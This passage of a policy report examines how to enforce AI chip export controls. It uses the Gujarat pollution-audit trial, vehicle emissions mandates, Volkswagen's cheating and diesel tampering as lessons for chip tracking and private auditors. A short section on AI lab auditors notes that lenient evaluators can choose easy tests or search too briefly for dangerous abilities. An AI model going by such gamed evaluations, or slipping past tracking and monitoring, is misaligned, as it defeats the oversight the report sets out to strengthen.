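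Some of the sales that American companies lose because of tracking will be sales to smugglers, which the export rules exist to prevent. Nvidia may not lose even that revenue while its chips are scarce, because other customers will buy the chips that smugglers' front companies no longer order. It would lose revenue only once supply catches up with demand. It would then also have less reason to enforce its own tracking requirement, because customers would be harder to replace.

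## Field experiments on who hires and pays the inspector

Under its tracking requirement, Nvidia checks customers whose orders it wants. Independent auditors hired instead would also have customers to keep, because the company being audited usually chooses and pays them. Four economists tested a different arrangement at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The Gujarat audit trial

Gujarat's High Court introduced pollution audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing. Each year, a plant that might pollute heavily had to hire a certified private auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured the pollution and sent a report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Auditors needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor for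 false reports and close a plant that filed no report.

In practice, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, learned from interviews, a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. The average price was about $480, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about $800. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the readings they reported. (Car owners who shop around for a lenient emissions test put garages under similar pressure.)

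The economists and the regulator ran their experiment in 2009 and 2010 on all 473 plants subject to these private audits in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A control group of 240 plants stayed under the old rules. The other 233, chosen at random, moved to a new arrangement with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
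- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned $700 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the most accurate half $1,050.

Late in the second year the colleges also rechecked some of the control plants. Auditors had reported 7 percent of these plants above the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found 59 percent above it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, with 73 percent falling between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, 44 percent of the colleges' readings exceeded the limits, compared with only about 16 percent of the auditors', which means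 the auditors were reporting roughly a third of the violations.

The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported higher pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the drop. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, with 39 percent of the auditors' particle readings still falling just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the colleges' readings.

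Plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the control group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The increase in the share of readings within the legal limits was also too small to distinguish from zero, because the plants that cleaned up were mainly the dirtiest ones and remained far above the limits. The average also depends on a few extreme readings, and the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the economists capped the top 1 percent of readings.

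The dirtiest plants stood to lose the most from an honest report. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in more than 70 percent of cases. It did so in under 10 percent of cases when pollution was less than 50 percent over the limit.

Each plant got the whole package, so the trial cannot show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest. But the economists expected the parts to work badly alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee and no rechecks can take the money without reporting more accurately, and one who faces rechecks but still depends on the plant for next year's contract has a reason to stay lenient. Nobody has tested the cheapest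 part on its own, so a government that copied only that part would have no evidence that it works.

The trial also does not settle who should bear the cost. Money raised for the study funded the central pool, so plants under the new rules got their audits free. The economists changed who chose the auditor and who handed over the fee. A regulator could fund the same pool with a levy on plants, and the auditor would be just as independent of any one plant. The full cost, including rechecks and pollution equipment, was around $1,300 per plant, compared with benefits that the economists very tentatively estimated at $7,300.

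Gujarat has required auditors to be assigned at random since 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials. The regulator also set auditors' fees in advance, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. The gains may not last in a permanent system, because the colleges that do the rechecking might eventually collude with the auditors.

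### More inspections and better monitors

Accurate information helped in Gujarat because the regulator was already willing to punish the worst offenders. Two other experiments in the state show how much this benefit depends on the regulator's willingness to punish.

In the first, which ran alongside the audit trial, the regulator doubled the rate of its own inspections at a random group of plants. According to J-PAL, each of these plants was certain of one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that the plants in the experiment complied only slightly more. Inspectors had to choose plants for the extra visits at random, and they found fewer extreme violators this way than on visits the regulator chose itself. When the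 regulator was free to choose, it visited half of all plants less than once a year and the suspected worst ones up to ten times. A simulation using the economists' model, rather than the experiment itself, implies that a visit the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one.

In the second experiment, the regulator ordered large coal-burning plants around Surat to install monitors that continuously measure the particles leaving the chimney and transmit the readings. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier randomised trial of the monitors alone found no effect on emissions. Under Indian rules, the regulator could use the readings to decide where to send an inspector, but it could penalise a plant only on the basis of samples an official had taken in person.

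In 2019 the regulator used the readings to run a market in particle emissions. It randomly assigned 162 of 318 plants to the market, where each needed a permit for every kilogram it emitted. Plants received most permits free, bought the rest at auction and traded them among themselves. Each plant also had to post a bond, from which the regulator deducted 200 rupees for each kilogram not covered by a permit, twice the maximum permit price. One plant emitted 4,716 kilograms in the first period but held permits for only 1,456. The regulator fined it 652,000 rupees (3,260 × 200), more than ten times what the missing permits would have cost. The plant had never posted its bond, so the regulator also closed it for two weeks.

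Plants in the market held enough permits 99 percent of the time and emitted 20 to 30 percent less than the control plants, which had the same monitors but faced the old rules. Part of the reduction came from the regulator cutting the total number of permits by more than a third in the early months, so the comparison measures the effect of the whole market, not just the fines. Still, the monitors had achieved nothing by themselves, so the market's rules must account for the improvement.

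Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence looks more like Surat's emissions monitors before the market opened. It can show an auditor where chips are, but Nvidia has not said what happens to a neocloud whose chips go missing. Surat's treatment of missing data would be easy to copy. When a monitor stopped transmitting, the regulator assumed an emission rate that became more punitive as more data went missing. As a result, plants in the market reported more reliably than control plants. A similar rule for chips would presume that a chip is missing if it stops responding for longer than a grace period, and would require the owner to prove otherwise. The June text of the Chip Security Act instead makes reports of failed checks optional.

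### Private auditors for exported chips

BIS carries out about 1,500 end-user checks a year across all controlled products, and has only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. To supplement these checks, *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a proposal by Grunewald published by IAPS, would have importers hire private firms to confirm that their chips haven't moved. BIS would accredit the firms and approve their inspection plans. It could make an audit a condition of a licence, or exempt buyers who accept an audit from needing a licence. Accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS and new specialists could compete for the work.

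Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visit larger sites more often. The estimated cost is $2.50 per chip per year, or 0.005 percent of the purchase price if a chip costs $50,000.

Seventy inspections a month is 840 a year, so each would cost about $3,000. That pays for roughly three days of one federal employee's time, at the $240,000 a year CBO allows. The budget is tight for a team that has to fly in, though local staff would be cheaper. Grunewald treats the cost as an upper bound because auditors would look for cheaper methods.

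The detection rate depends heavily on how many sites hold the chips. Suppose that a million chips sit in *N* equal data centres, that auditors pick a site at random for each of the 420 inspections they make in six months, and that a visit always exposes a diversion. The chance that they visit a particular site at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/*N*)⁴²⁰.

With 140 sites of about 7,000 chips each, this is 95 percent. With 1,000 sites of 1,000 chips each, it is only 34 percent, and getting back to 95 percent would take about 500 inspections a month and cost $18 per chip. Even that is less than 0.04 percent of the price, so the conclusion that audits are cheap survives a large error in the estimate. (Signal timing may be better value still, if CSET's simulation is right.)

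Importers would pay for the audits and taxpayers for the supervision. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need 6 to 14 full-time staff to run the programme. At CBO's rate, they would cost $1.4 million to $3.4 million a year, about as much as auditing the first million chips.

### Who should hire the export auditor

An importer that hires its own auditor is in the same position as a Gujarat textile plant was before the trial. If export auditors kept quiet about two thirds of the diversions they found, as the old pollution auditors did with violations, the 95 percent detection rate would fall to 32 percent.

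Accreditation wouldn't solve this. Gujarat already certified its auditors, limited how long they could serve a plant and threatened to decertify dishonest ones. Firms like SGS have more to lose than a small Indian laboratory, and Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in a concentrated market have stronger reasons to protect their reputations. But they add that the American financial crisis suggests those reasons are not enough.

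Penalties might do more, and BIS can impose large ones. In June 2026 it announced that the German company Bosch would pay $36 million over shipments to Huawei. But under the proposal BIS could penalise an auditor for failing to carry out its approved plan, and an auditor can make every planned visit and still misreport what it saw. BIS would also have to discover and punish false reports.

Suppose an auditor makes $10,000 a year in profit from a client and expects to keep that client for five years if its reports are favourable. Losing the client over an honest report of missing chips would cost the auditor $50,000. If BIS has a 1 percent chance of discovering a false report, the penalty must exceed $5 million to make lying unprofitable. If an independent team rechecks one visit in five and always detects a false report, the penalty need only exceed $250,000. A smuggler who has diverted 100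 chips worth $5 million in total could afford a $500,000 bribe, which would raise the required penalty to more than $2.5 million even with the rechecks.

A payment rule closer to the trial would keep the importers' money but take away their choice of auditor.

| | Old Gujarat rules | Gujarat trial | Export-auditor proposal | Closer to the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | Plant | Researchers, at random | Importer | BIS, at random |
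| Who pays the auditor | Plant | Central pool | Importer | Pool filled by a levy on importers |
| Fee | Negotiated | Fixed, with a bonus for accuracy in year two | Set by competition | Fixed, with a bonus for accuracy |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | 20 percent of readings repeated | Supervision by BIS | 20 percent of inspections repeated |

Repeating a fifth of the 840 inspections at $3,000 each would cost about $500,000 a year, or 50 cents per chip, raising the levy from $2.50 to about $3. BIS would have more administrative work, and importers would have to let in auditors they hadn't chosen, which a data centre with confidential customers may resist. Importers could perhaps veto a few firms, such as a competitor's affiliates, without regaining control of the result.

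A fixed fee gives up some of the price competition that attracts Grunewald to private auditors. In Gujarat, though, competition pushed the price of an audit well below the cost of doing one, because plants wanted favourable reports and didn't value accuracy. An importer with nothing to hide also gains little from a thorough inspection. If BIS lets importers choose, it should be suspicious of any firm that offers inspections for $1,000.

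BIS can assign auditors at random without choosing sites at random. Grunewald calls random on-site inspections the gold standard, but Duflo and colleagues give BIS a reason to reserve some visits for sites it already suspects. Every site should still face some chance of a random visit, because BIS may be worse at guessing where smuggling happens than Gujarat's regulator was at spotting dirty factories, which had often failed earlier inspections.

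### How far factories resemble data centres

Data centres probably share the problem that the trial exposed, but are less likely to see the same improvement. An auditor who depends on a client for future work is as tempted to file false reports in Johor as in Surat. The 80 percent fall in false reports comes from small and medium plants in one state, mostly textile mills, where an audit cost a few hundred dollars and no single violation was worth millions. Smugglers can afford larger bribes, and a company acting for a foreign military may not care about profit.

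Rechecking an inspection is also harder at a data centre than at a polluting plant. A plant that pollutes heavily will usually still do so ten days later, so a second reading tests the first. But a data centre owner who hears that inspectors are coming back may borrow chips to fill the racks, so the second team would have to arrive quickly and compare the chips' serial numbers or cryptographic signatures with the first team's records.

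The punishments also differ, since Gujarat's regulator could have a plant's electricity cut off and BIS cannot do that in Malaysia. BIS can refuse further exports, which is a serious threat to a growing neocloud but not to a front company that plans to disappear after one purchase. Some owners will also stay outside the system. In a given year, about 30 percent of the plants in the trial filed no audit report, whichever rules they were under, even though the regulator could legally close them for it. An export licence gives BIS more leverage than Gujarat's regulator had, because BIS can require an auditor before the chips leave the United States.

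### Auditors of AI labs

The same conflict arises when an outside body tests an AI model. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems, most of them American, in industries such as aviation, finance and telecommunications. Governments tended to do more of the auditing themselves where the potential harm was great, the risks uncertain and the information sensitive. For AI, the paper recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could audit a lab's security and management under public supervision. Public budgets and industry fees would together fund both. The case studies describe each system but don't measure which prevents more harm, so they are weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial on how auditors should be paid.

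AI labs have so far had a good deal of control over how they are evaluated. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers of the largest models to bring in independent outside evaluators, but normally leaves the developer to find and appoint them. Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body that doesn't depend on lab fees, but it needs a lab's agreement to test its models. A lab that dislikes the results could give the institute less time or more limited access for its next model. Having someone other than the lab pay evaluators therefore wouldn't make them fully independent unless the law also guaranteed them access.

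Rechecking results should be easier for AI models than for factory chimneys, because a second team can run the same test on an identical copy of the model. But a factory's auditor had a fixed list of pollutants, with a legal limit for most of them, and an AI evaluator often has neither. Without falsifying anything, an evaluator that wants to please a lab can choose tests the model is likely to pass, or spend two days looking for a dangerous ability that would take two weeks to find. An accuracy bonus like Gujarat's wouldn't prevent this, because a second team running the same weak test would get the same favorable result.

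Stein and colleagues divide an audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it, and different bodies can do each job. If a public institute wrote the tests and judged the results, private evaluators would have much less room to be lenient, even if labs paid them. The institute would need a large staff, potentially hundreds of people in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union. At CBO's rate, 200 employees would cost $48 million a year. A levy on the largest developers could easily cover that, but the law would have to fix the amount in advance. Otherwise, with so few companies paying, a lab unhappy with its results could threaten the institute's budget.

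## Vehicle emissions controls: mandates on manufacturers and tampering by owners

Inspecting millions of owners is expensive, so a regulator may prefer to put the duty on the few companies that make the product. The United States did this with car exhaust in the 1970s. Carmakers objected to the cost, then fitted emissions controls to most new cars within a year. Decades later, one of the largest carmakers cheated, and hundreds of thousands of truck owners disabled controls they had paid for.

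### Catalytic converters and who paid for them

In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut exhaust pollution steeply by the 1975 model year. It deliberately set limits that existing technology could not meet and based them on health rather than cost, according to Chen, Abeles and colleagues' *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (2004). Carmakers said the limits were unreasonably expensive and might put some of them out of business. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could grant a delay if the industry had tried in good faith and failed. It granted one, although Chrysler had spent only 10 to 16 percent as much on the problem as General Motors and Ford. When regulators extend a deadline because the technology isn't ready, they give reluctant companies a reason to put off developing it.

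The weaker limits that took effect in 1975 still halved the permitted hydrocarbons, from 3.0 grams per mile to 1.5. A carmaker faced a fine of up to $10,000 for each car that broke the rules. The law limited what came out of the tailpipe and let manufacturers choose how to meet the limits. Most chose the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust that turns carbon monoxide and unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water. In the first year, 85 percent of new cars had one. Most of the rest came from small foreign makers, such as Honda and Mazda, that used different engines.

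By one estimate, meeting the 1975 limits cost $207 to $352 per car, in 2002 dollars, depending on the engine. Tighter limits in 1981 brought electronic controls and a more elaborate catalyst, and the total cost of emissions equipment peaked that year at roughly $875 to $1,350 per car. It then fell slightly as manufacturers learned to make the parts more cheaply. Manufacturers had generally forecast higher costs. When EPA later compared forecasts with actual costs, its own were within 20 percent, while the manufacturers' ranged from 50 percent too low to 140 percent too high. EPA was judging its own forecasts, but the comparison is still a reason to discount chip companies' estimates of what a mandate would cost them.

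It has proved hard to determine how much of the cost of emissions controls buyers paid. Chen and colleagues could not detect the effect of the rules in car prices. Between 1979 and 1980, as the standards tightened, the average price of a subcompact rose by $465 while that of a midsize car fell by more than $2,000. Oil shocks and recessions affected prices far more than catalysts did. Carmakers could also recover money without raising the sticker price, by charging extra for equipment that used to be standard, fitting cheaper carpets and tyres, or leaving out armrests.

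The economist Robert Crandall and colleagues used a model of car prices and profits to estimate that manufacturers absorbed the whole cost in the first year and passed on about two thirds in the second. If a converter cost $300, buyers would have paid nothing extra in 1975 and about $200 in 1976. The delay is plausible, because a carmaker that has already tooled its factories to build a certain number of cars doesn't want to lose sales by raising the price. Crandall's team thought buyers might eventually pay the full amount.

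Official price statistics show little about who bore the cost of emissions equipment, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts compulsory equipment as an improvement in the car and removes the value of improvements from its price index. If a $300 device raises the price of a car by $300, the adjusted index doesn't move. On domestic cars of the 2001 model year, BLS valued all quality changes at $212.67 per car, including $67.65 for changes made to comply with the Clean Air Act. BLS bases these values on what the new features cost the manufacturer, so they show roughly what the equipment cost.

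### Old cars and old chips

When new cars become more expensive, some buyers choose used ones instead. This raises used-car prices, so some owners repair old cars they would otherwise have scrapped. Economists call this the Gruenspecht effect, after Howard Gruenspecht, who described it in 1982. It weakens emissions rules that cover only new cars, because the old cars that stay on the road usually pollute the most.

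Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015), in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, estimated that scrapping falls by 0.7 percent when the value of used cars rises by 1 percent. If owners in a state scrap 60,000 old cars a year and used car prices then rise by 5 percent, scrapping would fall by 3.5 percent, and 2,100 more cars would stay in use for at least another year.

When Jacobsen and van Benthem put this estimate into a model of fuel-economy standards, 13 to 16 percent of the expected fuel savings was lost through the used-car market. The loss from emissions rules could be larger, because an old car without controls may pollute several times as much as a new one while burning only somewhat more fuel. But it could also be smaller, because the catalyst of 1975 added only a few hundred dollars to the price of a new car.

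The AI chips that companies buy before any mechanism becomes compulsory correspond to the old cars, but they should matter for a shorter time. If carmakers sell the same number of cars every year and each lasts 15 years, only a fifth of the cars on the road have the new equipment after three years. Chip sales grow much faster, and Nvidia's revenue roughly doubled in the past year. If chip sales double every year, the first year under a mandate adds as many chips as all earlier years combined.

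| Years since the mandate | Cars with the equipment (constant sales, 15-year life) | Chips with the mechanism (sales double yearly) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 50% |
| 2 | 13% | 75% |
| 3 | 20% | 88% |

The growth will not last forever, but chips also become obsolete for frontier work within about four years. Unlike General Motors with a 1974 Chevrolet, Nvidia can also send new firmware to a chip it has already sold.

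Location checks cost too little to cause a Gruenspecht effect, in which owners keep old equipment longer because new equipment costs more, but a sealed enclosure that raised the price of new chips by 5 percent might have a small one. Data centres usually have a limited power supply, though, and new chips do more work per watt, so data centre owners probably respond less to used-chip prices than motorists do to used-car prices. The larger worry is that smugglers would pay extra for old chips because nobody can track them. Car buyers in 1975 had no comparable reason to seek out a 1974 model, apart from a dislike of the new emissions equipment.

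### Volkswagen

Between 2008 and 2015, Volkswagen sold about half a million diesel cars in the United States with software designed to get around the emissions controls, according to CleanTechnica's *Diesel Cheating May Involve Millions Of Pickup Trucks* (2020), and some 11 million worldwide. The software ran the controls fully during official laboratory tests and cut them back on the road, so the cars passed every test.

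Outsiders found the fraud more or less by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, paid engineers at West Virginia University well under $100,000 to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly complied. For more than a year after the results came out in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems. It confessed in September 2015, while EPA and California were refusing to approve its next diesel models.

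Volkswagen agreed in 2016 to spend up to $14.7 billion buying back cars, compensating their owners and reducing pollution elsewhere. The next year it accepted $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, or more than $7,000 for each of its American cars.

The health research on the case is unusually good because buyers believed these cars were clean, so pollution did not influence where the cars ended up. The economists Diane Alexander and Hannes Schwandt compared American counties as the cars arrived. Where the cheating raised car exhaust by 10 percent, the rate of low birth weight rose by 1.9 percent and the rate of acute asthma attacks in children rose by 8 percent. A team led by Steven Barrett at MIT used an air-pollution model to estimate that the extra emissions up to 2015 caused about 59 early deaths in the United States.

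Volkswagen was a good target for regulation because it was large, rich, easy to find and dependent on official approval for each new model. These traits made the punishment effective, but the company still cheated for years because regulators tested its cars only in conditions it could recognise. Nvidia likewise wrote the software that tracks its customers' chips, but BIS could guard against a lenient tool quite cheaply. It could have an outside laboratory buy a few dozen chips, move them without telling Nvidia, and check whether the tool detected the move.

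### Why diesel owners remove the controls

EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimated that owners or their mechanics had removed all the emissions controls from more than 550,000 large diesel pickups between 2009 and 2019, about 15 percent of the trucks of this type that came with controls. Over their lifetimes, the altered trucks will emit about 570,000 extra tons of nitrogen oxides. The Drive's *EPA Finds Rolling Coal Is Making Pollution Worse in America* puts this at ten times the total from the American cars in Volkswagen's emissions fraud.

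EPA says it has no estimate of the national rate of tampering, though news reports often treat the 15 percent as one. It counted trucks by adding up sales of the illegal products, known as *defeat devices*, from companies it had investigated. It confirmed 352,109 trucks, or 9 percent, from sales records. It extrapolated the other 205,000 or so by assuming that its records from distributors covered a quarter, a half or three quarters of each product's sales. It left out 12 product lines for which it had no figures and every truck whose owner had disabled only some of the controls, so the true share is probably higher than 15 percent. In a podcast, EPA (2023) passed on one enforcement official's guess that it could be as high as 40 percent of all diesel trucks.

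Some owners remove the controls because they cost money to maintain. Filters clog, sensors fail, and owners lose income while a truck is being repaired. Many diesels also need regular refills of diesel exhaust fluid, a urea solution that breaks down nitrogen oxides in the exhaust. If the tank runs dry or part of the system fails, the engine's software cuts its power, sometimes slowing the truck to a crawl. Other owners want better fuel economy or more horsepower. One business charged up to $4,500 per truck to disable the software that monitors the controls. An owner who pays $4,500 to save money must expect to save at least that much, which is $1,500 a year over three years.

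About half of the tampering in EPA's data involved trucks no more than three years old. Most owners would wait longer if they tampered only to avoid expensive repairs to worn-out parts. Some must have wanted the power or the fuel savings from the start, and others may have heard about breakdowns from other drivers and acted before their own trucks had problems.

The catalytic converter of 1975 gave drivers much less reason to interfere with emissions controls. Carmakers had met earlier limits by detuning engines, which wasted fuel, and the converter let them tune engines properly again. Chen and colleagues cite estimates that it saved the average buyer between $65 and $310 overall. But it needed unleaded petrol, which cost a few cents a gallon more than leaded. To save a dollar a tank, many drivers used leaded petrol and ruined a catalyst worth hundreds of dollars that they had already paid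 for. EPA surveys in the early 1980s found signs of this in roughly a tenth of the cars checked.

Tampering also varies widely by state. By EPA's count, owners in North Dakota had removed emissions controls from a quarter of the trucks built since 2003. Komanoff (2020), in *Takeaways from America’s Diesel Pickup Pollution Disaster*, used the same data to calculate a tampering rate of 27 trucks per thousand in California and 158 per thousand elsewhere. Manufacturers sell much the same trucks everywhere, and owners face similar repair bills, but California inspects diesel pickups and polices the sale of parts more strictly than most states. Other differences may contribute, since farms and oilfields depend on heavy pickups more than commuters do, but a sixfold gap suggests that enforcement against owners and dealers can offset much of the incentive to tamper.

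### Cheap penalties and the retreat of 2026

EPA concentrated on the companies that make and sell defeat devices, because there are far fewer of them than truck owners. By late 2020 it had settled more than 70 civil cases covering over a million devices. Aaron Rudolf of North Carolina was connected to more than 250,000 devices, and his penalties came to $10 million, or about $40 per device (Guillén, 2026, *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics*). Volkswagen's penalties per car were more than 180 times that amount. The law at the time allowed up to $4,819 per device, which would have brought Rudolf's maximum penalty to about $1.2 billion, but no small business could have paid that.

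Because fines were so small relative to sales, the threat of prison was probably much of the deterrent. The owner of the $4,500-a-truck business took in $4.3 million over two years and was fined only $25,000, but he also spent four months in prison. In January 2026 the Justice Department stopped criminal prosecutions for making, selling or installing defeat devices (Reichley, 2026, *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern*). In July President Trump pardoned nine people convicted of such crimes, including Rudolf and the owner of that business. The devices remain illegal, and a later administration could resume prosecutions but could not undo the pardons.

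Guillén notes that EPA launched its campaign against tampering during Trump's first term. Several of the convicted men argued that they were helping people who couldn't afford to repair their pollution controls. That defence would have had little appeal if the controls had cost owners nothing to run. Running costs first create customers for tamperers and later create voters who sympathise with them.

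In July 2026 EPA also proposed replacing the power cuts with visible or audible warnings, according to FleetOwner's *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule*. The proposal would delay by three years a requirement that controls last longer, and let manufacturers keep selling older engines if they pay a penalty. It would leave the limits on nitrogen oxides unchanged. EPA promises savings of $12 billion, and up to $6,000 per new truck, in its *Proposed Rule* (2026). Manufacturers have already begun to loosen the power cuts on existing trucks. Volvo and Mack expanded software updates in July to give drivers more time to fix a fault, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Mack, Volvo Expand DEF Derate Software Updates* (2026). As of 16 November, fleets were still waiting for the final rule, according to Clark (2026), in *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes*.

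Eight environmental groups objected in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026). They calculated that if 2 percent of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid, the extra pollution through 2055 would cause 16,200 to 37,300 early deaths. The 2 percent is an assumption, but their complaint that EPA made no estimate is fair.

Dropping the power cuts might reduce tampering, though the groups also argue that it would encourage it. A driver whose truck only shows a warning light has less reason to spend $4,500 on removing the emissions controls. But he can also ignore the light, let the exhaust fluid tank run dry and pollute nearly as much as if he had removed them. The power cut forces honest but careless owners to pay the running cost, and it pushes some other owners into removing the controls. Nobody has measured which group is larger.

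### Inspection stations that sell a pass

Periodic inspections are supposed to catch owners who tamper. In most places the owner pays for the test and chooses the private station that does it, much as the Gujarat factories chose their auditors. In 2003, Mexico City's 80 licensed stations had surveillance cameras and government-approved software, and officials visited unannounced. Even so, *Environmental Regulations and Corruption* (Oliva, 2015) estimates that 9.6 percent of car owners paid a bribe of about $20 to pass the test, which itself cost about $16.

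Corruption was the norm at the stations. In the 2012 draft of the study, Oliva found statistical signs of bribery at 63 of the 80. Newspaper reporters who took a dirty car to seven stations in 2002 got six certificates. The 9.6 percent figure is probably an underestimate, since it assumes some stations were honest that may not have been.

Oliva also estimated that eliminating the bribery and charging more for repeated tests would prevent 1,443 tons of pollution and save lives valued at $1.5 million, but would cost car owners $3.7 million. Most of these owners drive cars that would have passed anyway. By this estimate, Mexico City was better off tolerating some cheating than eliminating it this way.

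Chile offers a cleaner test of what makes stations lenient, because the government decides how many inspection companies may operate in each town. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, examined over 15 million inspections of older cars. When a competitor arrived, cars became nearly 10 percentage points more likely to pass at the existing company. Its pass rate on the emissions test alone rose from 90 percent to about 95, so it failed about half as many cars for emissions. The change was largest in towns that had previously had only one company. It began some months before the competitor opened, perhaps because the existing company wanted a reputation for leniency.

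Air pollution near the stations also rose by about 20 percent, which seems a lot for a 5-point change in the pass rate. Growing traffic may account for some of the rise, because the government mostly added competitors where the number of cars was increasing, although traffic growth would normally be gradual. The evidence on pass rates is stronger because it compares the same cars and companies before and after the competitors were added.

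Barahona and colleagues recommend a public auction of each area's inspection contract to a single company, which would lose the contract if it cheated. They estimate that in Santiago this would raise the benefits of inspection from 3.6 to 5.9 times its cost. Alternatively, the government could assign each car to a station. Their estimate counts against the proposal that accredited auditors should compete for chip importers' business. If BIS wants private auditors, it could let them compete every few years for the right to inspect a whole country, with the importers having no say in who wins.

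### Paying owners to retrofit

Mandates on new vehicles don't clean up old ones, so governments have also paid owners to reduce emissions from existing diesels. Since 2008, EPA has made grants for filters, new engines and replacement vehicles. It reports spending $629 million up to 2016 and improving about 67,300 engines, an average of roughly $9,300 per engine.

| | Car standards of 1975 | Federal diesel grants, 2008–2016 |
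|---|---|---|
| Who had to act | Every carmaker | Nobody (owners could apply) |
| Who paid first | Carmakers | Taxpayers, often with a share from the owner |
| Uptake | 85% of new cars had catalysts in the first year | Under 1% of older diesel engines in nine years |
| Cost per vehicle | About $200 to $350 | About $9,300 in public money |

Comparing the mandate on carmakers with the grants for old diesels makes the mandate look better than it should. A locomotive or a school bus costs far more to clean up than a family car, many grants paid to replace the whole engine, and each old diesel pollutes enough to justify a good deal of spending. But the gap in uptake is too large for these differences to explain. A carmaker designs a catalyst once and fits it on the production line, while a retrofit needs a mechanic, a suitable part and a vehicle off the road for days. The grant money also ran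 out long before all the old engines had been cleaned up or replaced.

California ordered owners of older diesel trucks to fit filters or buy newer vehicles by set dates, and since 2020 it has refused to register trucks that don't comply. Some owners received public help, but most had to cover the cost themselves. Volkswagen's settlement also provided nearly $3 billion to the states and other recipients for projects such as replacing old diesels.

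Updating the firmware on chips already in use would avoid most of the expense of a diesel retrofit. A physical add-on, such as a replacement network card, would have the same problems as a diesel filter and would not benefit the owner. A government that wanted such cards in existing servers would probably have to pay for them or, as California did, make them a condition of some later permission.

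### What carries over to chips

Vehicle emissions controls are strong evidence that when the law binds a few manufacturers that need official approval to sell, nearly all new products get the equipment, whoever ends up paying for it. The diesel evidence is also consistent with owners removing equipment because of its high running costs, but this is harder to prove because owners who wanted to avoid repairs often wanted more power too.

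If running costs drive owners to remove emissions controls, the risk that they will disable controls on chips depends heavily on the mechanism. An honest neocloud would save almost nothing by disabling a location check. A mechanism that slowed a $50,000 chip by 5 percent would cost its owner at least $2,630, similar to the price of removing a truck's emissions controls. At a data centre with 10,000 chips, the loss would exceed $26 million, enough to pay a team of engineers to look for a way around the mechanism. Regulators who want continuous monitoring of what chips do should therefore expect even law-abiding companies to press for exemptions, and some to cheat.

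Remote checks are the biggest advantage chips have over trucks. A stripped pickup looks normal until somebody tests it, which may never happen. If a chip has to answer a signed challenge every day, a failure to answer is detected at once, and no local technician can be bribed to pass it. Nvidia can also fix a firmware weakness across all its chips if owners accept the update. But the June text of the Chip Security Act requires no kill switches, so a chip that stops answering may face no equivalent of the diesel power cut. That spares honest owners the breakdowns that angered truckers, but the seller can threaten little more than refusing support and future sales.

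Smugglers and governments have different motives from truckers. A trucker wants to avoid a repair bill, and would usually leave the controls alone if they cost nothing to run. A smuggler wants to escape the check itself, so making it free for owners does not deter him. If a chip sells for $20,000 more in Shenzhen than in Singapore, a shipment of 1,000 is worth an extra $20 million, and he can spend much of that on defeating the mechanism.

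A state can spend even more on tampering, and it leaves fewer traces. EPA found the defeat-device trade because sellers advertised to the public and kept invoices. A government laboratory that learned to forge a chip's signature would have no customers to advertise to and would not have to fear American courts. It would also have good reason to forge signatures sparingly, to keep Nvidia from discovering the flaw and fixing it.

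## Payment cards: making whoever has not upgraded bear the fraud

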